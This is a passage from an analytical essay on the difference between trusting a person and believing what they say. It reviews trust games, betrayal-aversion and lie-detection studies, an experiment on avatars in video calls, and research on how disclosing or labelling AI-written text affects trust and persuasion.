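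Holton's account seems to fit these players better. Like his shopkeeper, they risk money on someone they don't expect to prove trustworthy, for a reason unrelated to evidence of his honesty.

But handing over the money doesn't always involve trust, even on Holton's account. When the researchers asked players why they handed it over, the most common answer was "It's only $5." Someone who has written off the money is not planning on getting it back. Someone who hands it over to avoid giving offence may be acting as if she thought well of the stranger, which is close to what Hieronymi calls an insincere expression of trust. Both hand over the money, so the experimenters cannot tell from that choice whether a player trusts the stranger.

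The players' feelings about betrayal are a better test of Holton's account. People say they would feel betrayed if they handed over the money and the stranger kept it all, as we would expect from Holton's account. But how betrayed they expect to feel does not predict whether they hand it over, so a questionnaire about betrayal, given to everyone in advance, won't identify the people who trust. This isn't evidence against Holton, who doesn't claim that a readiness to feel betrayed makes people trust.

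### Betrayal and bad luck

If being cheated hurts more than losing a bet, people might demand better odds from a person than from a lottery. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested this with 145 participants in the Boston area. Players could take a guaranteed $10 or a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, a stranger chose between $15 each and a split of $22 for himself and $8 for the player. In another, the choice between those two splits was random. In a third, the player's payoff was random and there was no second person.

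Players did not know the odds. Each named the lowest chance of getting $15 at which she would prefer the gamble to the certain $10. If the true chance was at least that high, she got the gamble, and otherwise she got the $10. This gave her no reason to overstate or understate her figure. In the version with strangers, the true chance was the share of them who had chosen to be fair, 9 out of 31, or 29 per cent. In the versions with chance, a draw from a bowl of 100 marbles, 29 of them white, gave the same odds.

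A player who wanted only to maximise her average winnings would have accepted any chance above two in seven (about 29 per cent). On average, players required a chance of at least 37 per cent when chance decided and they played alone, 32 per cent when chance decided and another person also received money, and 54 per cent when a stranger decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the extra reluctance to depend on a stranger a cost of betrayal.

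The size of this cost can be estimated. Let b be what the bad outcome is worth to a player who values every dollar equally. She is indifferent between the gamble and the certain $10 when the chance of a good outcome is

m = (10 − b)/(15 − b)

If m is 0.32, b is about $7.65, close to the $8 she would receive. If m is 0.54, b is about $4.15. So getting $8 because someone cheated her feels about as bad as getting $3.50 less than that through bad luck. This estimate is rough because it uses averages and attributes the whole difference to the bad outcome.

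Hardin can easily accommodate the result, because the pain of betrayal adds to what a player stands to lose. She then needs a higher chance of a good outcome before she takes the risk, even if she thinks the stranger is no more likely to cheat. The result fits Holton's account more directly, because he thinks that people regard those they trust differently from how they regard the weather. If players cared only about the money, it shouldn't matter to them whether they lost $2 through a stranger's choice or a draw from a bowl of marbles.

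Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that players may have disliked something other than betrayal, such as giving up control, having to judge a stranger, putting him in an awkward position or owing their winnings to his kindness. The researchers still think betrayal is the better explanation, because in other experiments employers have paid to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked, and a dislike of losing control wouldn't explain that. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues reported that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States also generally required better odds to rely on a person than to rely on chance.

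Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, question the method. Most people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, and this can affect the figures they name, although a perfectly consistent player would name the same figure whatever she guessed about the true odds. A player who is unsure how many strangers are fair might therefore require a higher chance from strangers than from marbles even if she didn't mind betrayal. Li and colleagues used a different method that measured attitudes to unknown odds separately, and found no aversion to betrayal. They did find that people respond less to differences in how likely a stranger is to be fair than to similar differences in luck, so people prefer to bet on luck when a good outcome is likely and on other people when it is unlikely.

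Other experiments found the opposite of betrayal aversion. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (2012), players with a 46 per cent chance of getting their money back were more willing to risk it on a person than on a lottery. In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (2020), Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 841 participants and made sure that players thought a good outcome equally likely in both games. They too found that people took more risks on a person. But in *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 42 participants took fewer risks with a partner who might take half their stake than in a gamble with the same odds.

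The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict. A player who refuses to hand $5 to a particular stranger may feel that she is insulting him, so the norm of respect would affect her choice. A player who names the lowest share of fair strangers at which she would hand over the money isn't turning anyone down, so the norm would not affect her answer. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also asked people for a simple choice. But their participants chose repeatedly, for stakes of one yuan or less, and were shown the odds, which may have felt more like gambling than like dealing with a person.

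Tang and colleagues also asked participants how happy each outcome made them. Participants were happier with a good outcome when it came from a partner than when it came from a gamble (8.29 against 7.76), and less happy with a bad outcome when it came from a partner (3.12 against 3.83). Both differences are in the direction that Holton's definition suggests, although happiness is not the same as gratitude or a sense of betrayal.

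### Telling lies from truths

In a basic trust game the stranger makes no claim, so the game can't show whether people believe what others tell them. Researchers who study lying usually record people telling the truth or lying, in about equal numbers, and ask others to say which is which. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 papers and other documents, covering 24,483 judges who had no training or special equipment. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

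They correctly classified 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies. As a result, they judged about 57 per cent of all statements to be true when only half were, a tendency called the truth bias.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains it with truth-default theory. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) says that people don't consider whether what they hear is true unless something triggers the question. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine thinks this default usually serves people well, because most communication is honest and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies.

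The arithmetic supports him. If nine statements in ten are true, someone who believes every statement will be right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who judges as well as Bond and DePaulo's average judge will be right only about 60 per cent of the time, because she rejects so many true statements. If only one statement in ten is true, believing every statement will be right 10 per cent of the time, and the average judge will still be right only about 48 per cent of the time. So people's ability to spot lies matters much less than how honest the people around them are.

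Critics dispute whether belief is a default. The psychologist Chris Street argues that people who lack good clues make an informed guess from the context. They lean towards belief because they know that people are usually honest, and towards disbelief when they have reason to think that lies are common. Truth-default theory also allows for suspicion in such settings, so the two views often predict the same judgements. They differ about what happens before any judgement. Most experiments on lying can't show this, because asking whether a speaker is lying raises a question that, according to truth-default theory, people wouldn't otherwise consider. Levine and a colleague have therefore asked people what they thought of a message without mentioning lies, and few mentioned honesty.

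Others object to the figure of 54 per cent because the speakers in these experiments are often students who lie about trivial things at a researcher's request. Some psychologists think that serious lies, told by people with a lot to lose, are easier to detect. Bond and DePaulo found, however, that accuracy varied little from study to study. Levine thinks people catch most lies by learning the facts or hearing a confession, often long afterwards, and seldom by watching the liar. If so, a judge who sees only a short recording has very little evidence.

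This default is hard to describe as trust in either philosopher's sense. If Martin reads that the report is ready and never considers that Ruth might be lying, he believes the email without deciding to trust her, as Holton's students may decide to trust their classmates. He also has not judged that she has reasons to be honest with him, as Hardin would require. He might be just as quick to believe a notice on a door. Holton could say that Martin's trust in Ruth shows in how he reacts if she turns out to have lied. Hardin could say that Martin has long held a belief about her reasons and does not need to think of it. Both replies are plausible for a colleague, but much less so for a stranger in a recording, whom people also tend to believe.

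People are poor at detecting lies, which gives some support to Hardin's advice about what to look for. If a speaker's manner reveals almost nothing about her honesty, Martin will learn more from whether she has reason to stay on good terms with him than from whether she looks him in the eye.

Levine applies his theory to AI in the 2026 essay, which opens with students who used references that AI had invented. A made-up reference looks like any other, so nothing prompts the student to check it, and Levine thinks misinformation in general takes advantage of people this way. He considers fact-checking the best way to find out whether something is true, but he also thinks most information is accurate enough. This makes sense, since nobody could check everything, but people then need a cue to check. With a human speaker, the cue is often a motive to lie. A chatbot that invents a reference has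 no evident motive, so its user may have no warning unless she already knows the literature.

### What questionnaires ask

Researchers who can't have people risk money often give them a questionnaire instead. Many questionnaires follow a model that the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995. It divides perceived trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is skill in the relevant area. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Employees filling in a typical questionnaire might rate whether their manager is good at her job, looks out for them and has a strong sense of justice.

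Martin could give Ruth different ratings on each. He might think her kind and honest but hopeless with figures, and so believe her apology but doubt her accounts. An average of the three scores would not show this difference.

The model does not fully match Hardin's account. A colleague who valued working with Martin mainly for what she got out of it could be trustworthy in Hardin's sense but score poorly on benevolence, which excludes that motive. Someone who keeps her promises purely on principle would score highly on integrity, but Hardin's account does not cover her.

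Mayer, Davis and Schoorman distinguished these judgements from trust, which they defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person, even one who can't be monitored or controlled, based on an expectation of what that person will do. Whether people act on that willingness depends on how risky the situation seems. So on their model a researcher might measure a judgement about a person, a willingness to depend on them or an act of depending on them.

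People can think well of someone and still not risk money on them, as Anna might with Ben's loan. In the trust game, by contrast, players have a low opinion of the stranger's honesty but hand over the money anyway, because refusing would be rude. Rating his honesty risks neither money nor his feelings, at least if he never sees the rating.

People's general attitudes to others are an even poorer guide. Many surveys ask whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. In 2000, the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues asked Harvard undergraduates questions like this before they played a trust game. The answers were better at predicting how much of the money students returned when someone trusted them than how much they handed over themselves.

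## The video-call experiments: less trusted, believed as often

Navajas Fernández and colleagues asked viewers in the same experiment to judge whether speakers were lying and to rate how trustworthy they seemed. Some speakers appeared as themselves and others through the video effects in ordinary meeting software. Viewers rated avatars as less trustworthy but believed them about as often, so the researchers concluded that trust and belief are distinct psychological processes. One of their two studies gives good evidence that the two judgments differ, but that isn't enough to show that they are distinct processes.

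### Six clips and three questions

The clips came from a Miami University research database of 80 people talking to a webcam about people they knew. Half of the speakers were Black and half white, and half were women. From each speaker's recordings, the researchers chose one true and one invented story, both positive in tone, for a total of 160 clips.

The researchers made three versions of every clip. The original version showed the unaltered recording inside a Microsoft Teams call. The retouched version added Teams' skin smoothing, lighting adjustment and virtual background. The avatar version replaced the speaker with an animated figure. The first author and an assistant designed the 80 avatars by hand to resemble their speakers.

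About 2,000 adults in the United States took part through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each watched six clips of about 40 seconds, three true and three invented, and never saw the same speaker twice. Viewers chose between two answers to the question about lying, and rated their own confidence and the speaker's trustworthiness on five-point scales. They earned $2 for about ten minutes' work, and another $2 if they judged at least five of the six clips correctly.

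Only 289 people, about 14 per cent, earned the bonus for getting at least five clips right. Someone guessing at random would earn it 11 per cent of the time, and someone with a 53 per cent chance of being right about each clip, roughly the average, would earn it 14 per cent of the time. Luck and a very slight edge would therefore produce about this many winners, so few viewers, if any, can have been especially good at spotting lies.

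The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two studies. In the uniform study, each person watched six clips of a single version, such as all avatars or all ordinary recordings. In the mixed study, each person watched two clips of each version in random order.

### What the video effects changed

The table gives the average answers. A trustworthiness score of 0.5 means "moderately trustworthy", and each step on the five-point scale is worth 0.25.

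| | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform study: trustworthiness | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.485 |
| Uniform study: stories judged true | 59.9% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Uniform study: judgements that were correct | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Uniform study: confidence | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Mixed study: trustworthiness | 0.499 | 0.477 | 0.419 |
| Mixed study: stories judged true | 59.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
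| Mixed study: judgements that were correct | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Mixed study: confidence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Avatars lowered trustworthiness ratings in both studies, but by much more in the mixed one. A fall of 0.08 is equivalent to about one viewer in three rating the speaker one step lower on the scale. When the researchers analysed the studies together, avatars lowered ratings by about 0.05 more in the mixed setting (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08). Retouching made no detectable difference in the uniform study and a small one in the mixed study.

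Viewers judged 57 to 62 per cent of stories true in every condition, although only half were. This is the usual truth bias, and neither retouching nor avatars changed it by a statistically significant amount. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 54 per cent. With the original clips, viewers recognised 62 to 64 per cent of the true stories and 42 to 45 per cent of the lies, much as in earlier research.

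Viewers' confidence in their judgements fell only in the mixed study, where it was lower for avatars and slightly lower for retouched speakers. The researchers connect this with uncertainty reduction theory. The theory holds that people look for information that makes a stranger easier to predict, and an animated face provides less of it.

After the last clip, viewers chose up to three cues, from a list of eight, that had most influenced their judgement. Those who had watched an original clip more often chose gaze and eye contact (42 per cent, compared with 17 per cent of those who had watched an avatar), facial expressions (30 compared with 14) and body language (30 compared with 11). Those who had watched an avatar more often chose tone of voice (42 per cent, compared with 20), fluency (52 compared with 33), how specific the story was (37 compared with 30) and whether it was consistent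 (29 compared with 16). These are self-reports, and viewers may be wrong about what influenced them.

Viewers judged who was lying about as accurately with avatars as with the original clips. The researchers take this as evidence against some psychologists' view that liars give themselves away through their faces and gestures, which predicts that avatars would make lies harder to spot. The evidence is modest, because viewers of the original clips were only two to four points better than chance, and losing that whole advantage would have been about the smallest change the study could detect. Accuracy didn't improve either, though Levine's theory suggests it might when people attend to the story instead of the face. This may be because viewers knew nothing about the speakers' lives and couldn't check what they heard.

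### Why avatars did worse beside real faces

The researchers explain the difference between the two studies with expectancy violations theory, which holds that people's reactions to others depend partly on how far those others depart from what is normal in the situation. An avatar stands out more when it appears between two ordinary faces than when it follows five other avatars.

Viewers may also have assumed that the speaker chose to use an avatar. If everyone on a call appears as an avatar, the reason probably has to do with the call, but if only some people do, they seem to have decided to hide their faces. One viewer wrote that people who use avatars "hide behind anonymity so they don't have to be responsible for their actions". In fact, the researchers added the avatars afterwards, but viewers had no way of knowing that.

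A more mundane possibility is that people who saw both avatars and faces rated the avatars relative to the faces, while those who saw six avatars rated them relative to one another. In that case, the uniform study understates how much less people think of avatars than of faces. Either way, the mixed study is probably the better guide to real meetings, because some people usually have their cameras on.

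The researchers describe their result as the Replicant Effect in video. Earlier work found this effect in written profiles, where readers could only guess which texts came from AI. Viewers here hardly had to guess. People in the mixed study saw two avatars each and reported an average of 2.2, and people who saw six reported 5.8. Viewers seem to have disliked the avatar itself, not the possibility that someone was secretly using one.

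That would also explain why viewers rated the ordinary recordings about the same whether or not they appeared alongside avatars. The ratings were 0.499 in the mixed study and 0.510 in the uniform study, a difference well within chance. By contrast, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Is Not Believing* that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones. Unlike cartoonish avatars, convincing fakes give viewers a reason to doubt real faces.

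### How far each answer moved

Trustworthiness ratings and verdicts on the stories use different scales, so a fall of 0.08 in one is hard to compare with a fall of two percentage points in the other. One way to compare them is to divide each change by the standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary) of the answers about original clips. The results below are calculated from the published figures.

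| Change from the original clips, in standard deviations | Trustworthiness | Stories judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform study, retouched | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Uniform study, avatar | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| Mixed study, retouched | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Mixed study, avatar | −0.30 | −0.04 |

In the mixed study, the 95 per cent interval for the fall in trustworthiness with avatars runs from about 0.25 to 0.36 standard deviations. The interval for stories judged true runs from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.02. The intervals are far apart, so avatars must have affected viewers' opinions of the speakers more than their verdicts on the stories.

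The mixed study, however, gives little reason to think that retouching a speaker's skin affects viewers' trust in the speaker more than their belief in the story. Retouching had a statistically significant effect on trustworthiness and no significant effect on belief, but the two changes were 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations, and their intervals overlap for about two-thirds of their length. One effect can be significant and another not significant even when the two don't reliably differ from each other.

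The uniform study has another weakness. The researchers had publicly committed to a sample of 1,000 before they began. After collecting those answers, they saw that any effects on accuracy were likely to be much smaller than they had assumed, and they doubled the sample. They disclose this and argue that it creates no risk of a false positive because they found no change in accuracy. That is right about accuracy, but they were also testing for changes in trustworthiness. Testing once, collecting the same amount of data again and then retesting gives roughly an 8 per cent chance of a false positive at one of those points, instead of the usual 5. The fall in trustworthiness for avatars was only just statistically significant (p = 0.032), so the finding needs to be replicated. The effect in the mixed study was far too large for this to matter.

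### As often, but perhaps less firmly

Although viewers believed avatars as often, avatars may still have some effect on belief. The researchers say that they could usually have detected a change of three to five percentage points, but could not have reliably detected a change of one or two. In the mixed study, the results are compatible with anything from a five-point fall in the share of stories judged true to a one-point rise. A three-point fall would mean that viewers rejected 30 more stories in every 1,000 because of the avatar.

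A yes-or-no question might also miss a change in how strongly people believe. Suppose viewers' degrees of belief follow a bell curve, and they call a story true whenever their belief passes some cut-off. If they call 59.7 per cent of stories true, the average belief is about 0.25 standard deviations above the cut-off. If avatars lowered belief by 0.30, as they lowered trustworthiness, the average would drop below the cut-off and viewers would call only 48 per cent of stories true. They called 57.7 per cent true, so the yes-or-no question can't have hidden an effect that large.

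A smaller fall in belief could have gone undetected. Suppose that a viewer's opinion of the speaker is only one influence on whether she believes the story, and that her belief falls by a third as much as her opinion does. Avatars would then lower belief by 0.10 standard deviations, and viewers would call about 56 per cent of stories true, a four-point fall that the data do not rule out. The results are therefore consistent with an ordinary view of how people judge what strangers tell them, in which their opinion of the speaker matters but so do the details and plausibility of the story.

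The researchers could examine this in their data by checking whether a viewer who gave a speaker a low rating was also more likely to call that speaker a liar, but the paper does not report this analysis. Its other analyses give mixed hints. Viewers who said they trusted AI more in general rated the speakers as more trustworthy and also judged more stories true, so something about the viewer affected both answers. But between a tenth and a fifth of the variation in trustworthiness ratings came from consistent differences between viewers, some of whom gave everyone high marks, while viewers hardly differed in how often they answered "truth".

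That last result may reflect the task. People who know they are in a study of lying, and who win money for sorting truths from lies, probably expect to see some of each. If they divide their answers to match, the share of stories they call true will stay fairly steady whatever they think of avatars. This matters most in the uniform study, where viewers who distrusted avatars had nobody else to believe instead. Viewers of the mixed clips could have called avatars liars more often than the other speakers, but they did so only slightly, if at all.

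The researchers suggest that the rate held steady because the avatars were strange enough to lower ratings but not to make viewers suspicious, so viewers kept believing people by default. But the question about lying had already raised the possibility that speakers were lying, and the steady rate fits equally well with Street's view that people guess from the context, which was the same for every clip.

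Avatars do seem to have affected how firmly viewers believed a story. In the mixed study, viewers' average confidence in their judgments was 0.046 lower for avatars, or 0.18 standard deviations. They were probably less sure both when they called a story true and when they called it a lie, so confidence could fall without changing how often they believed the speaker. This is a guess, because the paper reports only the average across both answers. Still, if belief comes in degrees, people can believe a speaker as often as before but less firmly.

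### Whether anyone trusted the speakers

The researchers report the rating as interpersonal trust, though they sometimes call it perceived trustworthiness, including in the hypothesis they tested. The bonus did not make viewers rely on the speaker's honesty, because they could win as much by spotting a liar as by believing an honest speaker. They only had to guess correctly which he was. Someone who trusts a colleague about a report does rely on the colleague's honesty, because a lie would harm her even if she half expected it.

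On Holton's account, then, viewers relied on their own guesses rather than trusting the speakers, whether they saw a face or an avatar. The viewer who complained about people hiding behind anonymity came closest to the participant stance, because the complaint was that such people avoid responsibility for what they do. The rating can't show how many others felt the same.

Hardin would reach the same conclusion for a different reason. The speakers in the clips had no relationship with the viewers to maintain. They had never heard of the viewers, most of whom would presumably never come across them again.

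Another difficulty is that the word "seem" in the question invites people to report an impression. Viewers in the mixed study called the avatars "weird", "off" and "hard to read". They might have lowered their ratings just as much if asked how friendly, competent or professional the speaker seemed. The researchers asked about none of these, so it is unclear whether avatars make people seem less trustworthy in particular or make a worse impression overall. A single question also combines ability, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman separated. A viewer who thought an avatar's owner was honest but silly might give a middling rating.

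Asking people about someone's qualities also doesn't measure whether they would act on what that person told them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who use language models for health information, measured the two separately. Participants agreed more readily that the models had good general qualities than that they themselves would act on what the models told them. Warnings about risks lowered all of these scores, but participants stayed just as confident that they could decide when to rely on a model. The study concerned trust in software, but ratings of a person could be just as poor a guide to whether people would act on what that person said.

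Navajas Fernández and colleagues suggest that AI in video calls may erode trust, social connection and willingness to cooperate even while people go on believing what they hear. But the viewers in their experiments had no opportunity to cooperate with anyone. In the trust games of Dunning and colleagues, players often handed money to strangers whom they expected to keep it, because refusing would have been insulting. If that norm extends to avatars, people might rate them lower on trust but cooperate with them just as much. An experimenter could test this with a trust game in which the stranger appears sometimes on camera and sometimes as an avatar.

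The researchers are more cautious about other limits. The lies were trivial, the speakers had little reason to fear discovery, and viewers could not ask questions. They also note that familiarity may soften people's reactions to AI in a conversation. Hardin's account would predict this, since someone who has worked with a colleague for years has better evidence of her intentions than her face on a screen. But people in hiring interviews and court hearings are often strangers. The researchers worry that lower confidence could make interviewers and judges hesitate, which is a reasonable extrapolation from the mixed study. More hesitation would have some benefit, though, because viewers were moderately to very confident but right only slightly more than half the time.

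### The paper's definition of trust

Navajas Fernández and colleagues first define trust as a relational and affective stance, citing Holton and Hardin. When they interpret their results, they describe it as an affective and relational judgement about another person's characteristics, again citing Holton. The difference between a stance and a judgement matters because their question measured a judgement.

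Holton did call trust a stance. His account is relational because it concerns how one person regards another, and affective only in the sense that people who trust are ready to feel betrayed or grateful. But he would not accept the later description, because his shopkeeper trusts her employee without judging him to be honest.

Hardin's account is relational but is neither affective nor about a stance. The terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a digital-records research project, quotes the opening page of his book, where his reason for trusting someone is a thought about that person's interests. Lahno (2004), in *Three Aspects of Interpersonal Trust*, observes that writers on trust broadly agree about trusting behaviour but disagree about whether the cognitive or the affective side of trust is more fundamental. He argues that an adequate account has to include the affective side. Navajas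 Fernández and colleagues define trust as affective, so they side with Lahno against Hardin. Karen Jones, who thinks of trust as a kind of optimism about another person, would have been a more natural source.

Holton's paper is also an odd source for the idea that people might go on believing a speaker after losing trust in her. His main claim about testimony is that trusting a speaker leads to believing what she says. He allows for belief without trust when a listener treats someone as an indicator, much like an instrument. But all of the viewers in these experiments treated speakers this way, including those who watched ordinary recordings. They listened for hesitations, looked for shifty eyes and judged whether the story was coherent, with money depending on the answer. If Holton is right, viewers did not trust the speakers in the ordinary recordings either, and the avatars removed some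 of the cues that viewers used to judge whether to believe them.

Holton argued that people can decide to trust but can't decide to believe. This isn't a claim about psychological processes, and it could be true even if trust and belief always rose and fell together. Nobody in the experiments decided to trust a speaker, so the results are no evidence for or against his distinction.

In the mixed study, an avatar made viewers think noticeably less of the person but changed their verdict on the story by, at most, about a third as much. This establishes a difference between the two judgements. Showing that they come from distinct processes would take more evidence, such as a change to the clips that affected belief but not opinions of the speaker. A single process can produce different answers to different questions. An employer who weighs all evidence in the same way may think that a candidate's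 crumpled shirt is evidence of whether he is organised, but not of whether he has the degree on his CV. Viewers may likewise have thought that hiding one's face reveals something about a person but very little about whether a particular story is true. Hardin could accept that description, because he thinks that trusting someone is itself a belief, and beliefs about different things need not change together.

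## Experiments on written messages: trust in the sender and belief in the text

People who watch an avatar can see that software has changed the message, but people who read an email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. Researchers therefore either tell readers who wrote a text, let them guess, or tell them nothing. Some experiments put different labels on the same text to measure how people react to the idea that a sender used AI. Others change the text without mentioning AI to measure how AI affects the impression a writer makes. The two methods have given almost opposite results for trust in the sender.

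### Hosts, teachers and freelancers

Jakesch, French and colleagues, including Hancock and Naaman, introduced the Replicant Effect in a 2019 paper also called *AI-Mediated Communication*. They asked Americans to imagine choosing an Airbnb host and showed each participant ten profiles, all written by real hosts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely each host was to keep a clean and safe home, to care about their needs, and not to harm or overcharge them. The researchers averaged the three answers, which correspond to ability, benevolence and integrity.

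In one experiment, some of the 389 participants believed that the hosts had written every profile. The others watched a short video of a fictitious AI system and believed that it had generated every profile. Both groups gave the hosts the same average rating, 66.6.

In another experiment, the researchers told about 200 people that AI had generated some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had generated a profile, the less they trusted its host. Each step on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated" was associated with a trust rating 2.5 points lower for profiles that had scored well in earlier research, but only 0.8 points lower for those that had scored badly.

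This doesn't show that suspicion reduces trust, because disliking a profile may lead readers to decide that a machine wrote it. The same doubt applies to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024), in which people evaluated press releases by fictional freelancers. Participants who suspected a freelancer of using AI thought less of the writing and were less inclined to hire that person, but bad writing may have prompted the suspicion.

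Jakesch and colleagues therefore ran a randomised test with 208 people. They chose 15 profiles that earlier readers had thought sounded like AI and 15 that had sounded human, all of average trustworthiness. When participants believed that hosts had written all the profiles, the AI-sounding ones scored slightly higher for trustworthiness, at 71.1 against 69.3. When the AI-sounding profiles were labelled as AI-generated, they scored 68.7 and the human-sounding ones scored 71.3. The AI-sounding profiles' score relative to the human-sounding ones was therefore 4.4 points lower with the labels, or about 0.26 standard deviations, which is close to the penalty for avatars in the mixed video study. The researchers named the effect after the replicants in *Blade Runner*, artificial beings who pass for human.

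Only about half of that relative loss came from lower scores for the AI-sounding profiles. The rest came from higher scores for the human-sounding ones, though that rise could have been chance. The penalty was at least as large with labels as without them, so people weren't reacting mainly to uncertainty about who wrote each profile.

In their comments, participants said that the AI profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, but rarely that they were inaccurate. Several resented the hosts. One called using AI "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about. Resentment belongs to Holton's participant stance, while the worry about future laziness draws on the kind of evidence that Hardin thinks trust should rest on. Nobody had to book a room, so the ratings measure perceived trustworthiness and not whether anyone would have relied on a host.

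*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found consistently that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Glessmer (2025) describes an experiment in which students trusted a teacher less if the teacher disclosed using AI to grade a test than if the teacher disclosed using a teaching assistant or said nothing. In marketing, disclosure reduced trust in both the person who made the content and the brand.

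Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, roughly whether people think someone's conduct is proper for their role. If a teacher grades with AI, students can't tell which part of the job the teacher did or who is responsible for the result. Glessmer also quotes their conclusion that people trust a person who uses AI even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. Doubts about AI's accuracy can't easily explain this, because the system working alone could make the same mistakes with nobody to correct them.

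A follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, breaks legitimacy down further. In an experiment with written scenarios, disclosing AI use lowered people's impressions of typicality, then commitment, then authenticity, and finally their trust. This order is hard to establish from questionnaire answers, because people who already distrust someone may call them uncommitted for that reason.

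Schilke and Reimann could not prevent the loss of trust by rewording the disclosure, telling people about the AI beforehand or making disclosure compulsory. But in an article for the University of Arizona, they report that people trust a user of AI even less if they find out about it some other way. This fits Holton's account, which predicts that people will feel betrayed when they find out late. It also fits Hardin's, since someone who hid their use of AI has given others a reason to expect less of them.

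### When readers don't know about the AI

Most AI-assisted writing carries no label. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied how readers perceive it. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination. An AI model then wrote a version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or level of agreement. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23 per cent of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases.

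About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales of 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. They also thought the writers were richer and better educated. The researchers compared these impressions with what the writers had said about themselves and found that AI had made readers less accurate.

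The researchers then had 802 new readers play a trust game with real money. Each reader could send any part of 20p to the writer of a paragraph, expecting the amount to triple. On average, readers sent 1.56p more to writers who had used AI. The difference was 0.58p where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer least, and 2.49p where it had changed them most.

This is the best evidence that AI affects how people treat a writer, not only what they say about one. It is less clear what readers were responding to. A polished paragraph about immigration is poor evidence of whether its author will share money with a stranger, so on Hardin's account these readers raised their expectations without good reason. AI also changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so much of the extra money may have gone to people whose own writing would have made a bad impression.

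Belief moved in the same direction as trust. Among another 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions on the proposals by 1.4 points more than paragraphs people wrote alone. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had changed impressions most, and there was no reliable difference where it had changed them least. If writing well makes people seem both trustworthy and right, a tool that improves their writing will help them seem both. The sender then has a reason not to mention the tool, because disclosure tends to reduce trust.

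### Headlines, arguments and labels

Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers thought headlines were less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when a label said that AI had generated them. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), this held whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute the effect to readers' assumption that AI had done everything without human supervision. Doubt makes some sense on that assumption, since no journalist would have vouched for the story, but the label also made readers doubt true headlines that a person had written.

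Labels seem to do much less to weaken longer arguments. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and some hope such rules will make readers think more critically. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message of about 100 words on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay salaries to athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told some readers that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

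| What readers were told | Average rise in support for the policy position | Accuracy rating | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert AI model wrote it | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| A human expert wrote it | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| Nothing | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

All of these are on scales of 0 to 100, and none of the differences between labels was statistically significant. The accuracy rating, which is the closest to belief in a claim, differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between the AI and human labels. About 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the lack of significant differences isn't because people ignored the labels.

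The study can't rule out a modest effect of the AI label. Compared with the human label, the 95 per cent interval for the change in support runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.8, so the AI label might have removed as much as a quarter of the message's effect. When the researchers left out readers who doubted the label, the estimated fall grew to 1.8 points and came close to significance. Older readers responded less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written. Compared with no label, which is how human writing would usually appear under a labelling law, the AI label made almost no difference.

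Two differences probably explain why Gallegos and colleagues found so much less doubt than Altay and Gilardi. Their label called the model an expert, so it recommended the model as well as disclosing its use. Their messages also cited statistics and quoted named specialists, whereas readers of a headline have little besides its source to judge it by.

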